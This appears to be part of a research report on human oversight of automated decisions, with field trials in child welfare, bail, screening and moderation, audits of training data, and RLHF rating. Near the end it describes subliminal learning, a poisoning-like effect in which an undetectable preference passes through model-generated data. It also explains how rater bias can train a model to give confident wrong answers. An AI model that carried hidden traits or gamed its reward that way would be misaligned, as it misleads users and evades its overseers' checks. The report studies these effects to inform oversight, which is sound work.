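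Alternatively, agents may be asking people about the wrong things. A developer can tell whether a plan suits the project but may not see what a long command will do. That would explain why users reject so many plans, and why Yan's participants did fairly well with everyday descriptions. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners' decisions depended on how risky an action was and whether it fitted the task, but they often could not see what the agent was doing in the background. Salerno and colleagues recommend that requests show whether the user can reverse an action. They also warn software makers against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may just be tired.

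The second reading explains more of the evidence, but no one has tested it directly. None of these studies planted a dangerous step in a plan to see who noticed, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't show what share of dangerous plans people would catch. Plans also leave out details, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later command.

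Checkpoints during a task are a possible compromise between checking every step and confirming only at the end, both of which participants disliked in *When Should Users Check?* (2025). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends human decisions at set points, chosen according to an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility, because people cannot approve every action in a long chain. Human review can work in some cases. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes how, in 2026, a software maintainer refused malicious code that an AI agent had submitted to a public project.

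### Mitchell and colleagues' case for redesign

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better approval requests would not be enough, because constant approvals tire people and, as Bainbridge warned, delegating the work erodes their skill. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would weaken the next round of review. They cite evidence for parts of this loop, such as people's preference for agreeable answers, but do not demonstrate the whole loop.

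They propose that an agent finish a logical unit of work, show all the changes together, and require explicit approval only for consequential steps. Employers would enforce breaks, rotate staff and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. Nobody would approve an action if they benefited from its approval. Employers would also plant errors. Yin and colleagues suggested doing this to set pay, but here a reviewer who missed an error would take a break or be retrained.

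One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent's user has to follow a plan as it unfolds and authorise its steps. They accept that better explanations and logs would help, but not that these would solve the problem, because a tired reader may not use them and no screen design can remove an employer's output targets. They also acknowledge that timing how long staff take over each approval, as they propose, is a form of workplace surveillance.

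The paper does not test these measures together, and the evidence for the individual measures is mixed. The fall in refusals during Anthropic's sessions supports giving reviewers breaks, if fatigue caused the fall. Mitchell and colleagues also want reviewers to record their own view before seeing the AI's, but doing so did not help the physicians in the heart-sound trial. The case for practice without AI gets stronger as automatic checks take over routine approvals, because Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

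## Human review in deployed systems: field trials and case records

Unlike laboratory experiments, field studies rarely have a known right answer for each case. Nobody can be sure whether a child needed a visit that the authorities never made, so each study relies on a measurable substitute, such as later hospital admissions, new arrests or cancers that appear between screenings.

### Child welfare screening

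In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk-scoring tool for phone reports of possible child abuse or neglect. Call workers decide whether to send someone to investigate a report (to "screen in" the report). The tool uses hundreds of items from county records to calculate a score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's predicted risk of ending up in care outside the home reaches 18, the tool labels the report a mandatory screen-in, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to override it.

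A software fault then made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so workers saw some scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores and compared them with those workers had seen. Workers screened in 66% of all the cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those given that label by mistake.

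Workers did better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. After visiting, investigators opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group and 15% of the others. This suggests the workers had picked out families who needed help.

The 57% figure also means that workers went along with most of the mistaken labels. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, so following a wrong score was not necessarily the wrong decision. There is no sign that the workers recognised the fault. They had heard the call and could open the family's records, which still held the correct history, and this information often supported the same decision as the correct score. Using it, workers protected families without having to suspect the tool. But these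 workers had learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues left open whether later recruits would do as well.

A 2022 study by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues asked whether the workers also reduced racial disparities. It reported that the tool alone would have screened in Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children, while workers using the tool had a gap of 9 points. That April, county staff told the researchers that some of their data contained errors and recommended different rules for excluding cases. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated the calculations:

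| Screen-in rates, Black and white children | First analysis | Corrected analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 71.0% and 51.0% | 67.9% and 50.0% |
| Workers using the tool | 61.8% and 52.8% | 50.2% and 43.1% |
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% and 41.2% | 50.5% and 42.7% |

The first row is hypothetical because the tool never decided anything by itself. The rates in that row are the share of children the tool rated high risk, as if the county had investigated all of them and nobody else. The main finding held after the correction, with a gap of 17.9 points for the tool alone and 7.1 for the workers. But the last row shows that the gap was 7.8 points before the county had a tool. The workers seem to have kept the tool from widening the disparity, which stayed close to its earlier level.

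A smaller gap is an improvement only if it does not leave children in danger, and the accuracy figures cannot show whether it does. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. In the corrected analysis, the workers were right for 50.4% and the tool for 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that the data could not show which was more accurate, noting that the predictions can influence the outcomes used to judge them and that workers were not trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that procurement and design had limited families' part in the system before any consultation began.

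A later trial in Colorado measured harm to children more directly. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly assigned households in a large county so that screening teams could see a risk score for only some families. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months from November 2020, and the researchers then followed the children's hospital records across the state.

Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries. They also did 0.05 standard deviations better on an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment. Teams investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they could see the score, so the improvement probably came from choosing different families to investigate.

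The evidence is encouraging but not conclusive, because the result for the index only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046) and the result for injuries did not (p = 0.068). The trial found no clear change in repeat reports or in removals to foster care, but it was too small to detect even a fairly large effect on removals.

With the score available, the teams investigated high-scoring children no more often than before, yet the children they screened out later came to less harm. The score summarised a family's history but did not cover the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. Meeting notes suggest that seeing the score led workers to talk more about who had custody and what had recently changed. Grimon and Mills also estimated the effect of having the tool select the 30% of children with the highest scores for investigation. Even on assumptions that favoured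 the tool, children would have done no better than they did with the teams, and more Hispanic and low-income families would have been investigated.

### Pretrial release and sentencing

Soon after an arrest, an American judge or court commissioner decides whether to release the person without payment or require cash bail. Many courts use the Public Safety Assessment, which turns age and criminal history into scores for the risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. Local rules convert the scores into a recommendation. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes a field trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that ran from 2017 to 2019. Staff calculated the scores for every case but put them in the file only for even-numbered cases.

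Commissioners' decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. In the final results, reported in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), commissioners released 58% of people with a new-crime score of five out of six when they could not see the score, and 45% when they could. New criminal activity followed in 28% of cases where the score was visible and 27% of cases where it was not. The trial found no significant change in missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

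Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. The score did not distinguish well between high-risk and low-risk people in this county, and bail may have made little difference. They estimate that the bail decision would have changed the behavior of only about 5% of those arrested. If so, even a perfect reviewer using a perfect score could have prevented very little crime by setting bail differently.

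It is harder to tell whether judges were right to depart from the score. If a judge requires bail, nobody finds out how the person would have behaved if released without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) worked around this problem in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, using interim data on 1,891 first arrests. They defined two kinds of mistake, releasing someone who then offends and requiring bail from someone who would not have offended. The records show only the first kind. But random assignment means that both groups contain about the same proportion of people who would not offend if released. If the groups are the same size and the judge releases ten more of those people in one group than in the other, about ten fewer people in that group face unnecessary bail. The researchers can therefore compare the groups' error rates without knowing either rate.

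Seeing the score did not measurably change how often the judge made mistakes, or make the judge's departures from it more accurate. Following the score alone would have meant requiring bail from more people who would not have offended. Whether the judge's decisions were preferable to the score's depends on the harm assigned to each mistake, as in the earlier arithmetic. For violent crime, the judge's decisions were preferable if an unnecessary bail requirement was at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who then committed a violent offence. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63.

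Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed a second trial of the same instrument, with 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. Judges there decided from written files without a hearing. They disagreed with the score much more often than the judge in Wisconsin, and in the opposite direction:

| Share of all cases | Wisconsin, score hidden | Wisconsin, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
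|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge requires bail, score favours release | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Judge releases, score does not favour it | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| All disagreements | 30.1% | 24.5% | 57.7% | 51.7% |

Showing the score reduced disagreement by about six percentage points in both places. In Utah, this mostly meant less cash bail. Whether that was an improvement depends partly on how much weight one gives to the harm of bail and of requiring it unnecessarily. Imai and colleagues found that the difference between judges with and without the score grew as they gave these harms more weight. People who received bail against the score's recommendation were rearrested more often than those released in line with it (14.0% against 9.8% when the score was hidden). Judges may have recognised some risks the score missed, but the difference could also reflect the effects of bail.

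A further problem is that judges may have aims other than the one the tool serves. Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines to help judges find low-risk drug and property offenders who could avoid prison, as *Judging Risk* explains. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the score but also systematically departed from its recommendations. The researchers detected no gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

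The 2019 working paper version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* reports that judges were consistently lenient with young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending, and seemed to use the risk scores less over time. This leniency is a mistake if the only aim is to prevent crime, but a judge may reasonably think that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old, which the score does not measure. The study is good evidence that judges' discretion weakened the tool's effect on crime, but only weak evidence that it made the sentences worse.

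### Breast screening and colonoscopy

Sweden's MASAI trial tested the use of AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. More than 105,000 women took part in 2021 and 2022. Half had the standard Swedish screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. For the other half, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, who made the final decision.

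In results published in 2025, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group. False alarms affected 1.5% and 1.4% of women, respectively, and radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do in the AI group. The benefit of finding more cancers is uncertain, because some would never have caused harm.

A better test is how many cancers appear between one screening and the next, since these include the ones that screening missed. Kristina Lång of Lund University, who led the trial, and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that there were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The researchers had set out to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher. The estimated rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met that standard but did not show that AI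 lowered the rate. Screening with AI also detected 80.5% of all the cancers that came to light by the end of the follow-up, compared with 73.8% in the other group.

This is strong evidence that when AI sorts mammograms, one radiologist can safely read most of them instead of two, at least with this AI system and experienced radiologists. It does not show how often radiologists corrected the AI, because no group had its mammograms judged by AI alone.

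*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how regular use of AI affects doctors' skills. The study used records from four Polish centres that had introduced an AI aid in late 2021 to highlight possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopies. The centres still performed some colonoscopies without the aid, so the researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

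Before the introduction of AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, doctors working without AI found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a difference of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). This fits Bainbridge's warning about fading skill, although three months is much sooner than one might expect skill to fade. Doctors who are used to a highlighted screen may also search less actively when the highlights are missing, and that habit could be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

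The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes could explain some of the fall. The centres performed many more colonoscopies in the second period, so doctors may have been more rushed, and the patients examined without AI may have differed from earlier ones. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but could not rule out these explanations. Even so, a hospital that expects its doctors to take over when the AI fails now has a reason to check how well those doctors work without it.

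### Content moderation

Large platforms receive too many posts for people to read them all. A typical system uses a classifier to score how likely each post is to break a rule. It removes posts with high enough scores, sends doubtful ones to a moderator and leaves the rest alone. Moderators also handle user reports and appeals, and their decisions become training data for the next version of the classifier.

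TikTok reported that it removed about 189 million videos in the second quarter of 2025, about 0.7% of uploads. Automated systems removed 163.9 million of these without a moderator's decision. TikTok restored 7.4 million videos after further review, about 4% of the total removed. This figure is a minimum estimate of wrongful removals because it includes only the mistakes that someone noticed. It also doesn't cover harmful videos that stayed up.

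Meta estimated a much higher error rate in January 2025. It had been removing millions of items a day, and one or two in every ten of these removals might have been mistakes. It then limited automated enforcement mainly to illegal content and the most serious violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation, and waited for users to report lesser ones. Within a few months it reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half, and that bullying and violent content on Facebook had increased slightly. Meta measured its own performance after a decision it wanted to defend, but the results show the expected trade-off, in which a less aggressive classifier makes fewer wrongful removals and misses more harmful posts.

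When the pandemic began in March 2020, YouTube sent most of its reviewers home and let its classifiers remove more videos without a human check. Removals rose from about 6 million in the first quarter to 11.4 million in the second. The number of appeals roughly doubled, and the share that succeeded rose from about 25% to about 50%. YouTube had chosen to remove too much when in doubt, so the comparison overstates the difference reviewers make when a platform keeps its thresholds the same. Still, the company considered the loss of precision serious enough to bring reviewers back to more of the work later that year.

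Classifiers spare moderators some of the worst material, but people still have to review what the classifiers cannot settle. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to current and former American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. In Kenya, a psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators, according to court filings that *The Guardian* reported in December 2024. These moderators were suing Facebook's owner and its contractor, so their diagnoses cannot be used to estimate how common the disorder is among all moderators, but they do show that human review can cause reviewers serious harm. The earlier count of corrected and introduced errors does not include this harm.

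### What the better results had in common

The clearest difference between these cases is how much information the reviewers had beyond the system's inputs. The Allegheny workers had heard the call, and the Colorado teams knew the current allegation, which their tool did not use. The physicians in the heart-sound trial had little except the recording that the AI had also analyzed. A reviewer who has only the system's inputs can still notice when it misreads them, but is less likely to know when it is missing something. Colorado officials chose to keep the tool's inputs narrow, and Grimon and Mills think this helped remind workers that their own knowledge mattered.

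The time reviewers have for each case probably matters too. The Colorado teams discussed each family together, and the benefits came mainly in complicated cases, including those that took at least 15 minutes. The Swedish trial reduced the number of readings and concentrated double reading on the images most likely to show cancer. A platform with millions of doubtful posts cannot give its moderators comparable time for each one. None of these trials varied how long reviewers had, so the size of the effect of time is unknown.

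Reviewers need the authority to override a score, but having it does not guarantee better decisions. Allegheny's workers overrode about a third of the "mandatory" labels even though they needed a supervisor's approval, and the Colorado teams could ignore the score entirely. Judges also had full authority and could depart from the score for good or bad reasons, but seeing it did not make their decisions measurably more accurate.

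The evidence for feedback comes more from the laboratory results than from these field studies. A radiologist can learn from a biopsy whether a suspicious spot was cancer, and from a later diagnosis that an earlier reading missed something. A child welfare worker may hear what an investigator found, but often learns nothing about a family that nobody visited. The Colorado teams improved their choices without regular feedback of this kind, so it is not essential in every setting. It may matter more for keeping reviewers accurate over several years, which none of these studies measured.

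### Why override rates do not measure quality

Organisations often report how frequently reviewers change a system's output, because this is easy to count. In the earlier notation, if reviewers change every error they catch, the override rate is

e·c + (1 − e)·f

where e is the system's error rate, c the catch rate and f the wrongful override rate. Very different reviewers can produce the same total. Suppose a system makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 outputs, and reviewers correct 600 of them while spoiling 90 correct outputs. They have changed 690 outputs, or 6.9%, and removed about half the errors. Now suppose another system makes 200 errors, and its reviewers correct 60 and spoil 630 correct outputs. Their override rate is also 6.9%, but they have raised the number of errors from 200 to 770.

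A falling override rate is equally ambiguous. The system may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped looking.

The rate also depends on which outputs reach a reviewer. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had one language model sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers by topic, using eight reasonable setups. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but a rule that sent every output with a confidence score below 0.99 to a person would have flagged 0.9% of outputs under one setup and 41.0% under another. The method used to extract the scores did not always capture the model's confidence in its final answer, a detail an organisation could easily overlook. On 191 questions, all eight setups agreed on a label that differed from the human coders' label, so sending a reviewer only the questions on which the setups disagreed would have missed all of them.

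The court trials also show that disagreement with a tool can be hard to interpret. When the Wisconsin judge could not see the score, the judge's decisions differed from the tool's recommendations in 30% of cases, but these were not overrides because the judge had no recommendation to reject. When the score was visible, they differed in 24.5% of cases. A county that recorded only the 24.5% figure might have concluded that its judge was ignoring the tool. Hiding the recommendation in a random share of cases lets an organisation measure how much seeing it changes decisions. To find out whether those changes are improvements, the organisation also needs to follow what happens to the people concerned.

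## Human audits of training text and images

People can also look for faults in the text and images a model will learn from, but they cannot check all of it. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words), or about 11 trillion words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 375,000 years to read it once. In practice, people read small samples, write the rules that software uses to filter the rest, and check some of what the software flags.

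### From web pages to a training corpus

*Olmo 3* (2025) records each stage of this work for a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. Most of the training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The developers started with 252.6 billion documents and kept fewer than one in 25:

| Stage | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Collected from the archive | 252.6 billion |
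| After rules on source, length, symbols, repetition, spam and language | 38.8 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After cutting passages repeated across documents | 9.7 billion |

In the first stage, software discarded pages that came from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, were too short, too long or too repetitive, or were not in English. Rules like these are crude. For example, FineWeb's software drops a page if about two-thirds of its lines are shorter than 30 characters, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), which removes menus and lists of links but probably also many poems.

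Another program then scored the remaining Olmo pages for quality. The developers had trained it using forum explanations and chatbot conversations as examples of good text and a sample of web pages as examples of bad text. They left out low-scoring pages and repeated some of the best ones up to seven times. The blocklist, the thresholds and the choice of examples reflect human judgement, but software decided what to do with each page.

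People were more directly involved in filtering 156 million PDF files for private information. Human annotators helped determine which types of document people do not intend to publish and which personal details matter. For example, a conference paper and a bank statement may both give someone's name and employer, but only the paper is meant for the public. Language models then applied the resulting rules and removed about 7.6 million files (4.9%). The model that checked for sensitive details processed only the first page of each file, so it would have missed a passport number on a later page.

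A small number of human labels can determine which documents are kept in a much larger corpus. For *Polish ModernBERT* (2026), people labelled 2,520 Polish documents as high or low quality. The researchers trained a classifier on four-fifths of them, found that it agreed with the human labels on 96% of the rest, and used it to filter the whole corpus. At that accuracy, a classifier would make about four million errors in a corpus of 100 million similar documents. Some of these errors would remove good text. An auditor who samples only the finished corpus will never see that text, so someone also has to read a sample of what the filter removed.

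### Speakers checking text in their language

Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*, showed that small samples can reveal serious problems in a dataset. Fifty-one volunteers checked text from 205 language-specific collections in five public datasets, usually 100 lines from each. Fifteen samples contained no correct sentences, and less than half the text was usable in 87. Much of the text labeled Hawaiian in one dataset was Twi, a language of Ghana. The volunteers concentrated on the smallest collections, so these figures do not describe the datasets as a whole.

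The problems had gone largely unreported because a few big languages dominate any overall average. In mC4, a dataset covering 101 languages, 93% of lines were correct when the researchers weighted each language by its size, but only 72% when they counted every language equally. An auditor has to sample small languages separately to see their problems, as with the day labourers in the earlier sampling example.

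Some of this checking does not require someone who speaks the language. In one dataset of translations, volunteers who did not know a language well agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time on whether a line was right or wrong. Anyone can see that a file labeled Japanese is full of Spanish and French. But a non-speaker could take up to two hours to check 100 well-formed lines, while an English speaker could check 100 good English sentences in under two minutes.

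Repairing a bad collection is harder than spotting one. Kreutzer and colleagues tried filtering the worst translation data with a language-identification program. In the Lingala collection, this raised the share of correct text from 8% to 80%, but it also removed half of the correct sentences and shrank the collection from 22,000 sentences to 3,000, which is probably too few to build a translation system.

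A more recent audit used larger samples. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages. Native or fluent speakers read an average of 348 documents in each of 23 languages. They found little pornography (below 2% in most languages) and few documents in the wrong language. The main exception was Bosnian, where an estimated 66% to 75% of documents were in the wrong language, mostly Serbian.

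Findings like these are less precise when the sample is small. If 10% of a sample is faulty, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 22% with 50 documents and from about 7% to 14% with 348. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), which describes the previous version of the corpus, used samples of only 50 documents from each group of web crawls in each language, too few to draw firm conclusions about how the groups differed in a single language.

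A larger sample does not help when annotators disagree about what counts as a fault. One Czech annotator judged 34% of the HPLT 3.0 text unnatural, and another judged 1% unnatural. The published interval for Czech, 24% to 30%, contains neither figure because it accounts for sampling error but not for differences between annotators. Asking volunteers whether a text is in Czech is much more reliable than asking them whether the Czech is natural.

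It is less clear how much bad text harms the finished model. Across 21 languages, Kreutzer and colleagues found that translation quality correlated with the quality of the audited text (0.44), but more strongly with the amount of text (0.66). *Does Corpus Quality Really Matter for Low-Resource Languages?* (2022) reports a blind test in which native speakers rated 100 Basque documents from each of three corpora and clearly preferred one. Models trained on the three corpora nevertheless did about equally well on tests of language understanding. Such tests might miss faults that a Basque speaker would notice in a conversation, but the result is a reason to doubt that cleaner text always makes a better model.

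### Wrong labels in test sets

Errors in test data can mislead developers about which model is better. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten widely used test sets, the labelled examples on which researchers score finished models. Software used a trained model's predictions to flag labels that looked wrong, and paid workers then checked flagged examples. About half of the flagged labels were wrong. The researchers estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3%, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. These are minimum figures because the workers did not check examples the software had not flagged.

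### Rare faults and abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B, published by a German non-profit, is an index of 5.8 billion links to web images, with captions. The developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained it on parts of the collection. In December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B included many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse.

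Child-protection organisations keep databases of digital fingerprints, called hashes, of known abuse images. Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, used software to compare these with the hashes of images in the dataset. The Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers never viewed the images, and that a Canadian child-protection centre confirmed matches where possible. Thiel also used classifiers and searches for similar images to find new candidates, which outside organisations then verified.

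Random checks would have been impractical. LAION (2024) reports 1,008 validated links, or about one in 5.8 million. By the rule of three, which divides three by the fault's rate, someone would have to look at about 17 million random images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 1,008. At ten seconds an image, that would take 24 years of full-time work and turn up three on average.

LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version in August 2024. It had compared its own fingerprints with 16.2 million from its partners and removed 2,236 links, many of them probably dead. LAION describes this figure as an upper limit on the links to abuse images that its partners knew about. The dataset could have contained more, because comparison with known images cannot find those that nobody has reported.

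To reduce that risk, LAION also removed about 65 million links for which a classifier rated the image as almost certainly unsafe and the caption contained suspicious words. That is roughly 29,000 links for every match with a known image. Removing so many makes sense because missing an abuse image does far more harm than losing a harmless picture from a huge collection. LAION had also filtered the original dataset, and concluded that filters were not reliable enough without the fingerprint lists.

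### Personal data in CommonPool

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) estimated how much personal data was in DataComp CommonPool, a public set of 12.8 billion captioned images. They used software to search a random sample of 12.8 million images for personal details, then inspected the flagged items themselves because many were false alarms. They found credit cards, passports, driving licences and children's birth certificates.

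Counting résumés took them a lot of checking. A keyword search produced 3,634 images that they could download. They discarded those that were illegible, obviously fake or not résumés, which left 805. They then looked for each person online and counted a match only if at least three details agreed, such as job title, city and university. They confirmed that 168 of the résumés belonged to real people. Scaling up to the full dataset, they estimated that it contains 136,000 to 200,000 such résumés. Some of those they found disclosed disabilities, criminal records, or the birth dates of the applicants' children.

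The audit also tested the software that CommonPool's creators had used to find faces so that the download program could blur them. Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector on 100,000 random images and checked by hand the 1,445 where it found a face and the original software had found none. Of these, 854 showed real human faces. The researchers estimate that the original software missed faces in between 100 million and 119 million images in the full dataset. This estimate leaves out faces that both detectors missed. Most of the missed faces that the researchers found were small, which makes the people harder to identify.

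By the time of the audit, people had downloaded CommonPool and its subsets more than two million times, so correcting the original dataset would leave those copies unchanged.

### Faults that more reading would not reveal

A collection can have faults even when every document in it looks fine. According to *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), about 17% of the documents in the Somali part of HPLT's previous version were exact copies. Someone reading 100 random documents from nearly a million would rarely see the same one twice, but a computer can easily find every copy. HPLT 3.0 removes near-copies across the whole collection in every language except English, Russian and Chinese.

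Oepen and colleagues counted the sources of documents in HPLT 3.0 and found that in up to 25 of the smaller languages, especially African ones, more than half of the documents come from biblical websites. A speaker would rightly approve each page as good text in the right language, but a model that learned the language mainly from scripture would have seen little of how people talk about everyday matters such as a rent dispute or a fever.

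Counting a corpus's sources reveals imbalances, but identifying who is missing requires outside knowledge of who ought to be there. Filters can widen these gaps. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an earlier corpus from the Allen Institute, acknowledges that "quality" filters select text by inherently ideological criteria. A filter trained on encyclopaedia articles as examples of good writing may reject text in a dialect, and nobody checking the remaining pages will notice that it is missing.

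Other effects may leave nothing in the data for a reader to notice. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported what they called subliminal learning. They told one language model, the teacher, that it loved a particular animal, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, then trained a student model on the rest. The student sometimes took on the teacher's preference, although it had never seen the instruction or the animal's name. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that human readers and AI judges find little or no trace of the preference in such data.

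The effect may be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced it with LoRA, a training method that adds a small set of adjustable numbers to a model and leaves the original ones unchanged. In one test, a student's answers about its favourite animal mentioned wolves 50% of the time, up from 9% before training. The figure was only 13% when the researchers left out a short opening instruction that the student had seen throughout its training. The effect disappeared when they retrained the whole model. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that retraining the whole of a much smaller model did pass on a preference, so the training method does not fully explain the effect.

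Reading more of the numbers would not expose the effect, however common it turns out to be, because they contain nothing a reviewer could recognise as a fault. A developer would do better to record which model generated each piece of training data, find out how that model behaves, and test the student model after training. Researchers have also found that a small number of documents can change the behaviour of a model trained on a very large corpus.

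### What affected people can check, and what they can see

Speakers of smaller languages are the clearest case of affected people who can improve a corpus. They can spot text in the wrong language within minutes, and they are among the people who lose most if nobody does. But they are hard to find, and *GlotCC* (2024), which presents a corpus of minority languages, describes the shortage of native speakers as the bottleneck in this kind of audit. Its audit of samples in 653 languages relied largely on clues from the original web pages, such as country flags, contact addresses and language codes. These clues can suggest that a page is in the right language, but they can't show whether the text makes sense.

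People whose personal details are in a dataset know things an auditor does not, such as whether they posted a résumé themselves or sent it to a single employer. But they have to discover that their details are there and then persuade someone to act. Hong and colleagues describe a person who found their own medical records in LAION-5B and asked for them to be removed. One of the dataset's creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. Organisations can sometimes do this for them. Human Rights Watch gave LAION 399 links to images that might reveal private information about children, and LAION removed the matching entries even though it could not confirm that all of them were sensitive.

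Almost everything known from these audits concerns datasets that anyone can inspect. Hong and colleagues point out that companies often do not disclose what they train on, so outsiders cannot tell whether closed datasets are cleaner. Researchers have prompted ChatGPT to reproduce passages of its training data, including personal details, which proves that the data contained those passages but not how common such material is. Outsiders can get more access through a lawsuit. In 2024, lawyers and experts for *The New York Times* searched OpenAI's training data on computers that OpenAI had set up for the newspaper's copyright case.

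The EU's AI Act gives everyone a more limited view of training data. Since August 2025, developers releasing new general-purpose models in the EU have had to publish a summary of their training content, and those with older models have until August 2027. The European Commission's template for the summary covers the names of large public datasets and the measures taken against illegal content. For text and images that the developer collected from the web, it covers the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, though small companies can list fewer. The template does not require developers to hand over any documents.

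A Bosnian speaker might therefore learn that a developer had used HPLT 3.0 and look up its problem with Serbian. If the developer had collected its own web pages, the speaker would see only a list of websites and could not tell which pages the developer had kept or which it had labelled as Bosnian.

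## The people who label data and rate model answers

In a later stage of training, developers adjust a model towards the answers that paid raters prefer. Audits of the training corpus do not cover this stage. Raters who keep missing the same kind of error can teach the model to make it in every conversation, whereas a reviewer who misses an error in one benefits file harms one applicant.

### How a choice becomes a score

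The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer uses thousands of raters' choices between pairs of answers to train a second model, the reward model, which can give any answer a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

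Training sets the reward model's scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. If raters picked answer A over answer B in 73 of 100 comparisons, A would score about 1 point more than B. Equal scores mean raters are equally likely to pick either answer, and a gap of 2 points means they have about an 88% chance of picking the higher-scoring one. In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more common.

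Raters' random mistakes do limited damage. Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time but press the wrong button in a fifth of comparisons. They then choose A 68% of the time, and the gap between the two answers' scores, measured in log-odds, shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still scores higher.

When raters consistently make the same error, collecting more ratings of the same kind only measures that error more precisely. Suppose raters can seldom check the facts, so accuracy adds only 0.2 to an answer's score while a confident tone adds 0.8. A confident wrong answer then scores 0.6 higher than a hesitant right one, and the reward model predicts that raters will prefer it 65% of the time. When the language model lacks a fact, it can raise its score only by sounding confident. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preferences for long answers and for fluent wrong ones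 among the common errors in rating data, and its remedies include fact-checking and expert raters.

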